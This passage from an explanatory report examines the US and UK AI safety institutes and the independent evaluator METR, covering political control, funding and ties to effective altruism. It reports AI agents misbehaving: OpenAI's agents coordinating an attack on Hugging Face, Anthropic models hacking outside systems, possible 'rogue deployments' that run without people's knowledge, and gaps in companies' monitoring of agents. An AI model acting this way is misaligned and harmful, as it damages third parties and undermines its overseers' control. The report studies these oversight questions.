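His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. In a statement to The Daily Signal (*Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026), the department gave no reason and announced only that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also act as director of the institute. Raman still held both jobs in November.

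### Claude Mythos and the June order

While the White House was removing a former Anthropic researcher, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let only a small number of organisations use the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The article discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120.

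Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. The institute signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that month. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

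Trump was about to sign an order on AI security in May when officials withdrew it at the last minute, with technology executives already at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*. He signed a later version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the arrangement for testing models has several parts:

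- Officials develop a classified set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in the section on testing authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

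The order set a 60-day deadline for designing this framework and put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge. NIST, which houses the institute, only had to be consulted, although the institute already had a voluntary testing programme that also covered biological and chemical weapons.

The government soon went beyond voluntary measures. On 12 June it imposed export restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that Anthropic took both models offline. The institute appears to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities, but Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

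### Whether the government needed effective altruists

The officials who mattered most in this change of policy had no reported ties to effective altruism. They included Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Worrying that someone might break into banks does not require a view about future generations. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff and a political strategist who had seldom dealt with AI policy, took Bessent's concern seriously, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

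This is good evidence against a strong version of the influence claim, that governments treat AI as a potential source of catastrophe only because people in the movement tell them to. A defender of that version could answer that the alarm came from Anthropic, which built Mythos, described the danger and restricted access, and whose founders have long-standing ties to the movement. But officials did not have to rely on the company's account, because the NSA was using the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also matched Mythos's abilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so officials would have learned of the danger even if Anthropic had said nothing.

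A more serious objection is that the movement had supported the earlier work that developed the methods. Officials in 2026 already had an institute with agreements, tests and trained staff. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that assessments under the June order might build on the institute's existing evaluations, a process that began under Biden. RAND, with effective altruist funding, had helped draft Biden's order, and Christiano had designed tests at the institute. Ball had warned in 2025 that if the administration abolished the institute, it would have to go to considerable trouble to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere. The administration's policy therefore cannot show what a government would have done if the movement had never existed.

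That inheritance mattered more for some types of risk than for others. The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models were dangerous. The agency has long employed experts in breaking into computers, so it could probably have devised a test of hacking ability without help from anyone in AI safety. But few people outside the field had ever tried to build tests of whether a model would deceive its supervisors, and the June order did not call for any.

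The order covered only part of what critics mean by the movement's agenda. It concerned cyber attacks, which governments had worried about for decades, and left out extinction and loss of control. Loss of control came up again in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would monitor the "alignment" of their models during training and use, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Christiano and MIRI had devoted much of their work to alignment, and the administration accepted it in the same month that the Defense Department was posting slogans against effective altruism. Amodei was among the signers, so people close to the movement had some part in the accord, but the attack on Hugging Face had given everyone else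 a reason to sign.

People in the movement may have affected the timing of US policy more than its outcome. Biden's officials asked for tests of dangerous capabilities in 2023, when it was still unclear whether models had any, and some of the advice they received came from organisations with effective altruist funding. Trump's officials waited until a model could do the damage. On this view, the movement's main contribution was to get governments to start preparing about three years earlier than they otherwise would have. That would be considerable influence, though less than critics allege, and proving it would still require showing that Biden's officials would not have acted on their own.

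The change had other motives, and some of what looks like caution about AI was an effort to control the companies that make it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, points to a security memorandum of 6 June that let the government end contracts with suppliers who repeatedly acted against its policy, and he connects it to the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use.

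### The end of publication

A week after Trump signed the June order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. The Journal cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One of the last reviews NIST published was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model the institute had tested in April.

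Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter accompanying his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's work on cyber defence but asked the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible. His main example was its research on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd belongs to the president's party and wanted America to win the competition with China, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as part of a campaign by effective altruists. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

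Five months after the halt, the institute had not resumed publishing. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions. Critics feared the White House might alter or play down findings to please the industry, while others thought closer contact with Trump could bring the institute more attention and money.

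### What damaged the institute's credibility

The evidence that ideology distorted the institute's work is weak. Many of its staff probably worried about catastrophe, and that may have affected which tests they ran. But nobody has identified a published result that they got wrong because of this worry, and outsiders could repeat the tests on any model they can access. The institute's official duties since 2025 are a better reason for suspicion. It has to assess American and Chinese models while helping to secure American dominance of international standards, so a foreign reader may wonder whether its criticism of DeepSeek is impartial.

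Political control is much better documented. The White House removed one director over his former employer, and officials stopped the institute from publishing. The informal reporting line is less certain because the evidence for it comes from two anonymous sources. There is no evidence so far that anyone changed a finding, but staff do not need an explicit order to know which results would be unwelcome. Platformer describes a related fear, that an administration with power over model releases might use it to block models it considers "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

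Congress gives the institute $10 million a year, and Transformer put its total for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. Its British counterpart has several times as much. One bill in Congress would raise the US institute's funding to $20 million and give it a permanent basis in law, and the draft of another would authorise $100 million. With so little money, the institute can test only a few models, though it can still be honest about those. The problem grows as models do more on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told AP that checking whether an agent booked the right flight is not enough, since it may have made a serious mistake on the way. Someone has to examine every step, which takes far longer.

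Secrecy has done the most damage, though some of it is justified. It makes sense to classify part of the work on cyber attacks, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power station would help anyone who wanted to do the same. But the institute does not need to stay silent about every model. When it published its methods and results, readers could check whether its staff were exaggerating danger or the White House was hiding it. Now they cannot, and if the institute announces that a model is safe, whether people believe it will depend largely on what they think of the president.

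## The UK summit and the AI Security Institute

The British government also set up a testing body that drew on a research field funded largely by effective altruist donors. In September 2023, Laurie Clarke's *Politico* report "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" linked the prime minister's new interest in extreme risks to the movement. Bordelon made much the same accusation about Washington a month later. Yet the UK institute has kept the same chair through a change of government and still publishes research, while its American counterpart has lost two directors and had to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

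### From adoption to safety

Some people in Britain had worried about AI catastrophe since about 2012, when the London company DeepMind began to produce impressive results, but official discussion was mostly about bias and discrimination. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that left existing regulators to regulate AI lightly in their own fields. It also promised £100 million for a taskforce. A minister later told Parliament that the money was meant to "help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI".

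The emphasis soon moved from adoption to safety. In June, the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the investor Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce, and promised "vital AI safety research". In September, ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and gave it the job of evaluating the risks of the most advanced models.

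Paul Christiano and David Krueger, the two people with the best-documented ties to effective altruism, probably did not cause this change, since they appear only in the September progress report, three months after the government had promised safety research. Hogarth, who had called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* that April, is a likelier influence, though Sunak may have chosen him because Sunak already shared his concern.

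Another possible influence was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join the science department in April. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. When Hogarth arrived, Rajkumar was the department's only researcher with experience of frontier AI. This is a clearer statement of one adviser's influence than anything Bordelon found about the Horizon fellows. But the investigations into the taskforce that followed Clarke's report do not mention Rajkumar, let alone connect him to effective altruism. Sunak had also heard directly from the industry when he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May.

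### The advisers and their ties

*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, describes "several adherents" of effective altruism on the taskforce but names only two. Its other two subjects, Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford, were there mainly because of their links to technology companies.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Reported tie | Kind of association |
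|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy; living with Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI | Professional and personal, with the movement |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research | About $2.3 million in grants from the movement's funders; freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, its careers organisation | Grantee and freelance worker |
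| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy | Head of an institute with grants from both |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board and Sunak's representative for the summit | Two founders of DeepMind invested in his company | Technology industry |

Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), a shorter version of the investigation, states that Krueger "personally received" the $2.3 million. The phrase may be misleading, because Krueger led a research group at Cambridge and grants to academics usually pay for students and equipment.

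Both versions leave out most of the advisory board. Three of its seven initial members were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a fourth was a family doctor. Intelligence officials had their own reasons to care about cyber attacks and biological weapons, so the taskforce might well have taken up those subjects without effective altruism's influence.

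The movement's money was more visible among the outside organisations that worked with the taskforce. Its donors had funded four of the six named in September: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND and the Center for AI Safety. The others were Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help design tests of AI's social effects. ARC Evals was part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, so he was advising a public body that had partnered with his own organisation. The taskforce said its appointments would follow the department's usual rules on conflicts of interest. But the department did not reply when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

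The taskforce had few alternatives to hiring from the AI companies and the donor-funded groups if it wanted people who had tested such models. Its first recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Redwood and two other safety research centres. Within 11 weeks the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and Hogarth's second progress report (2023) gave the figure as 150 years by the end of October.

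### What the Bletchley summit covered

Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focused on two dangers of frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control. It said that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were better left to existing international processes and national policies.

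The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four discussions of risk on the first day. Three were about misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's effects on society, including election disruption, bias and global inequality. Present harms therefore had only one session, but the organisers did not deny that these harms mattered. Clifford told a House of Commons committee that he regarded unacceptable bias as a safety risk, according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament.

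Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to Sunak calling it a "missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, as well as trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers. The letter, quoted at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), called the summit "a closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks. It gave examples of what AI was already doing to people, such as workers fired by an algorithm and loan applicants unfairly profiled by postcode.

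The complaint about access was fair. The government invited only about 100 participants to the summit. It held four official events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association, but none of these partners represents workers or people harmed by automated decisions.

In the passages that Cantwell-Corn quotes, the signatories blame the companies that build frontier systems and "now seek to shape the rules". These passages do not mention effective altruism. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an analysis of the summit, also attributes the shift towards existential risk partly to American technology companies, but adds that no rules are likely to work without the support of those companies' leaders. Spiked's opinion piece *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) attacks the movement itself.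 It borrows Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL label and concludes that "the weirdos have captured Westminster".

### How the declaration ranked the risks

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a joint declaration at Bletchley. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) discusses present harms first and calls them urgent, but almost all the new work it proposes is on frontier risks.

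| | Present harms | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Bias, loss of privacy, lack of transparency, deceptive content | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| How serious | "Significant risks" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| How urgent | "Critically important", with "necessity and urgency" in addressing them | Understanding and addressing them is "especially urgent" |
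| What governments would do | Welcome efforts under way elsewhere | Share evidence, develop policies and safety tests, support a research network |

The critics were right about the ranking, since governments made new plans for one group of risks and welcomed other people's plans for the second group. But the declaration never uses the words "existential" or "extinction". It is also hard to see how a few advisers in London could have persuaded the Chinese government to endorse a fringe belief, although the British hosts set the agenda and governments readily sign vague statements.

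The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies how AI affects society, has warned that defining AI safety by extreme risks would exclude every existing system from international efforts. The declaration covered some existing systems, because it defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, but it excluded most of the software used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview.

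A private session on loss of control discussed more radical ideas, including tighter restrictions on frontier AI and perhaps a pause in parts of its development (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, 2023). On the second day, eleven signatories of the declaration, not including China, and ten companies instead backed cooperation on safety testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). The companies were to give governments early access to their models, though Sunak gave few details, according to Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (2023).

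Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the University of Oxford (2023) that the summaries of the discussions "strongly highlight the necessity for AI regulation", but that Sunak had called legislation premature. His position weakens one of The Citizens' accusations, that big companies were using fear of catastrophe to keep out competitors, because voluntary tests that applied only to those companies could hardly do that.

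### The 2025 change of name

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to start a team on criminal misuse.

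Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start, which was only partly true. Sunak had asked the institute to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had looked at whether AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce prejudice in transport and emergency services.

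People concerned with present harms saw the announcement as a retreat. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared that nobody would deal with harms the government had promised to tackle. Kyle (2025) answered this point ten days after the announcement in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was addressing bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination. Such projects may produce useful tools, but they do not replace a public body that tests leading companies' models for bias.

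The institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, but its remaining work gave people worried about loss of control less to complain about. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers" but said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. Dario Amodei, whose company had just signed an agreement with the government on using AI in public services, welcomed further work with the institute.

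When the Trump administration renamed the US institute four months later, it also dropped discrimination, but its new mission did not name loss of control. Britain kept loss of control, the more speculative danger, while dropping discrimination, which already affects people. The movement may have had some indirect influence on that choice. Kyle's source for the danger of losing control was the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, who had advised the taskforce. But Bengio was a famous scientist with his own reasons for concern, and ministers would probably have listened to him without the taskforce.

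Ministers may have given up work on bias to please Washington, or simply to give the institute a narrower job, but fear of extinction does not explain the decision. That same week, the government had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international statement on AI in Paris. It also promised that the institute would stay out of "freedom of speech", which addressed a complaint the American right had made about AI testing bodies.

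### The institute's standing in 2026

The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profits. Hogarth still chairs it. His vice-chair, Jade Leung, has been the prime minister's AI adviser and led OpenAI's governance team. She earlier helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which received money from Open Philanthropy, so the claim about staffing is still true of the institute's leadership.

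The institute's reputation comes partly from its funding. Its initial £100 million was worth about $125 million in 2023, which is more than eight years of funding for the US institute at its 2026 level of about $15 million a year. The British institute can therefore pay its own specialists and test more models.

The institute's published findings have been useful and often unflattering to the companies. Kyle reported in 2025 that models had performed as well as someone with a doctorate on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers could get around the safeguards of every model they had tried. The institute also publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which lets outsiders follow its results over time.

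The institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. Kyle called its tests "not a barrier to market access", and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in them. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf (2025) warned that superficial checks might lead to AI being declared safe for military use before it was ready, and wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". She knew the institute's early work well from leading Trail of Bits' collaboration with the taskforce in 2023.

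After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the same letter, the chair expressed concern that Clifford had taken a global lobbying job. That concern was about his ties to companies, not to effective altruism. The Citizens had questioned his ties to the technology industry three years earlier.

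### Why the links did less damage than in Washington

Salaries are a more important difference than the institute's place in the civil service, which does not explain much by itself. The British government hired and paid its own AI researchers, whereas donors paid the Horizon fellows who advised Congress. A British critic could object to where officials had worked before, but could not say that a billionaire was paying them. The US institute was also part of a government agency, and that did not protect it. The UK taskforce belonged to a department that was responsible for its spending and appointments, but Sunak had given the chair to an investor who reported directly to him.

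Publishing test results helps readers judge the British institute, but it cannot explain why the institute escaped the early attacks. Both institutes published results in 2024, some of them jointly, and critics had attacked Christiano's appointment in Washington before those results appeared. The British institute is not fully open either. In Munich, Kyle said it would test models from any country but that "we can't discuss these results publicly", and he promised to share them with allies.

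Support from both main parties is a better explanation. Sunak's Conservatives created the institute, and Labour kept it. Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023 and stayed on after the July 2024 election, with new terms in December 2024 and February 2025, according to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The US institute's first director, by contrast, left within weeks of Trump's return to office.

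I think the parties agreed mainly because Britain's policy placed almost no burden on anyone. Britain asked for cooperation and passed no law on frontier AI, whereas Biden's reporting rules and California's SB 1047 gave investors a reason to attack the people behind them. The public had little reason to take sides either. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the summit a success for the prime minister but doubted that voters would notice.

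Comparing two countries cannot separate these causes, and a larger budget may also have helped by making the institute less dependent on donor-funded partners. But if the absence of binding rules protected the institute, a law making the tests compulsory should lead to more attacks on its staff for their associations.

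## METR, an independent evaluator with effective altruist ties

The British institute helps fund METR, a US non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR is not part of any government and cannot force companies to give it access. Its ties to effective altruism became a political issue in September 2026, after Dario Amodei suggested it as a watchdog for the AI industry.

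In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked every leading company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. He named METR as an example and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Governments also use METR. The European AI Office pays it to help assess loss of control, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate that month. Since the US institute has stopped publishing its reviews, METR is one of the few organisations that examine American AI companies from the inside and publish their findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that it is not.

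### Origin, money and rules

METR began in 2022 as the evaluation team of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* As METR's *Updates* records, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center, and it became a separate non-profit under its current name that December.

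METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, out of $38 million for joint work with RAND. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million more in commitments from the previous six months. METR's named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which are not effective altruist organisations. They also include Longview Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are part of the movement's funding network. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, but says its list is incomplete.

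METR has several rules on money and conflicts of interest:

- It accepts no payment for assessing risks, according to METR's *Featured Research*.
- It takes no money from AI companies, but does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models.
- It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that they direct, as METR's *Why donate?* explains.
- It tries to remove conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies.

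The rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier EA Forum post, Barnes said METR was open to their donations if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's "conflicting incentives".

### The attacks of September and October 2026

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Substack writer Kevin Bass called for a congressional investigation in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass (2026) argued that METR could not harm Anthropic without risking its own funding, and that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and funded the organisations that funded METR.

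Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* does not verify the claims but gives figures that probably explain the $7.7 billion. *Forbes* had estimated the donated stake at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic, and 0.8 percent of the company's $965 billion valuation that May is $7.7 billion. Bass therefore presented an upper limit as a minimum. Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he did not benefit from them personally. This answers an accusation of greed, but the foundation would still have more to give away if the shares rose.

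METR takes no money from Anthropic, so "payroll" is wrong. Gyges found a better-documented link in a $10 million grant to METR from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR, but admits there is no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14 percent of that total. Tallinn's fund is a more direct link, because Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

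Other critics relied more on the movement's beliefs. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objected to METR's new eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside systems. It warned of "evaluation bias, moral dilemmas, fraud, and corruption" but gave no example of a false finding. The newsletter DataRepublican argued that effective altruists want to control both AI development and AI safety, and that they think even a tiny chance of extinction justifies almost anything. Someone who reasoned that way might exaggerate a test result, but the newsletter did not examine any of METR's results.

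The Stanford Review criticized a report that METR and Redwood Research published on 26 August about their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part. The newspaper said the report gave "technical grounding" to the AI employees' open letter. But the letter had appeared four weeks before the report, so its signatories could not have relied on it.

The newspaper's evidence about the investigators is stronger. Barnes founded a student effective altruism society in 2015. Hjalmar Wijk, who wrote the report with Ajeya Cotra and others, had worked at two of the movement's research groups. Cotra had worked at Coefficient Giving and is married to Christiano. These facts support the staffing claim, but the newspaper does not identify an error in the 91-page report.

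Critics could quote what Cotra wrote that week on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. She said this was her personal view. An investigator who draws public lessons from a case so soon will look less neutral, even if every fact in the official report is correct.

The investigation's limits are a better reason for caution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that its three authors spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. OpenAI also removed information before publication. The authors wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it, but readers cannot verify this.

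### A shared social circle

Evaluators can be biased even if nobody pays or instructs them. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic, used to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded work at the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that staff who investigate grants are often close to the community that receives them. An evaluator who wrote a damning report on Anthropic might upset friends, former colleagues and people who could one day fund or hire them.

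Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with the people being audited would normally have to step aside. The same circle might also push evaluators to exaggerate, because many people in it already fear AI and would welcome evidence that they are right. METR could therefore be too kind to Anthropic, too alarming about AI, or both. The August report is consistent with all of these possibilities, since bad news about OpenAI would please people who fear AI and also help Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

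Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board weeks after his wife had investigated OpenAI. If he was already discussing the seat in August, she had a conflict of interest that would have favoured OpenAI. The Stanford Review mentions the marriage but not the board seat.

### What METR's findings suggest

If METR served a campaign of alarm, it should rarely publish anything reassuring. The table lists ten of its better-known findings.

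| Date | Finding | Effect on alarm about AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The length of tasks that AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years | Raises it |
| July 2025 | AI tools slowed experienced software developers down | Lowers it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents had several unknown weaknesses | Raises it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 presented its evidence clearly for the most part | Lowers it slightly |
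| May 2026 | Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion | Raises it |
| May 2026 | Agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge | Raises it |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research | Lowers it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face | Raises it |
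| October 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring systems also had unknown weaknesses | Raises it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier | Raises it |

Three of the ten are reassuring, but this count is almost useless as a test of bias. Suppose an honest evaluator would reach a reassuring finding 40 percent of the time, and a biased one 20 percent of the time. If *p* is that share and the findings are independent, the chance of exactly three reassuring findings out of ten is

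120 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)⁷

This comes to 21 percent for the honest evaluator and 20 percent for the biased one. Nobody knows the right share, because it depends on how dangerous AI is. The individual findings are more informative, especially those a campaigner would have had reason to hide.

The 2025 trial is the best example. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. It then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. METR (2025) cautioned that the result reflected early-2025 tools in one setting.

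The result was awkward for anyone claiming that AI would soon speed up its own development, but METR publicised it. Ten of the 23 press reports listed on METR's home page date from 10 to 21 July 2025, just after METR published the trial.

Newer estimates from METR suggest that AI saves developers time, contrary to its 2025 result. In a follow-up reported in February, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though both margins of error included no effect. Many developers now refused to do some of their tasks without AI, which probably removed the tasks where it helped most, and METR decided to redesign the experiment. It would be wrong to cite the 2025 result as evidence about the tools of late 2026.

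METR published its judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the first day of the period that the Hugging Face investigation later covered, according to the version on Redwood Research's website. The judgement may have been right, because a model can help hack a company without being able to replace AI researchers. But it was only partly reassuring by METR's own standards, because METR's May review had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it (METR, 2026).

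That review is also evidence against favouritism. METR wrote that Anthropic's survey on the use of its models provided "little evidence" about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR's March review (2026) was milder, so METR does not appear to attack or approve everything the company sends it. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding on Anthropic's speed with Amodei's calls to slow down.

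A determined critic could explain away even that finding, since shareholders may welcome news that their company is moving faster. Under Bass's theory, alarming results count as advertising for Anthropic and reassuring ones would count as leniency, so no results could clear METR of the charge or prove that its staff had not softened a sentence for a friend.

### Safeguards that do not depend on trust

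Readers can trust an evaluator more if its procedures would expose or limit bias, whatever its staff believe. METR has some of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Does METR have it? |
|---|---|
| Published methods | Mostly. It published the data and code for the 2025 trial, and its reviews of Anthropic's reports describe how it carried them out |
| Replication | Only in part. Others can repeat tests on public models, but not those that need a company's internal models or records |
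| Mixed funding | Largely. It has many donors and bars company money, but accepts free tokens |
| Disclosed ties | In part. It admits to social ties in general terms and has a conflict-of-interest policy |
| A second evaluator from another milieu | No |

METR's findings are hardest to replicate where replication would be most useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the finding on rogue deployments. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could reveal. They had no editorial control, but outsiders cannot check what they held back.

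METR could easily improve its disclosures. Epoch AI, a research institute that does take money from companies such as Google, lists its donors and the sums they gave. If METR did the same, readers could work out how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, another evaluator, accepts the principle behind this in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which says that AI evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries.

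Redwood is too close to METR to serve as a second evaluator from outside its circle. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was under contract to METR during the August investigation. METR's website now lists him among its technical staff. A cybersecurity firm or a university group with different funders would be a better check if it worked separately and had the same access. The British institute has the expertise, but it is METR's partner and donor.

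Such a group will be hard to find, because few people outside this circle have done the work. Barnes told Business Insider that METR itself could not hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands.

METR's biggest practical weakness is that the company can end its access, and another evaluator would face the same problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away. The comparison would hold only if METR had a legal right of access.
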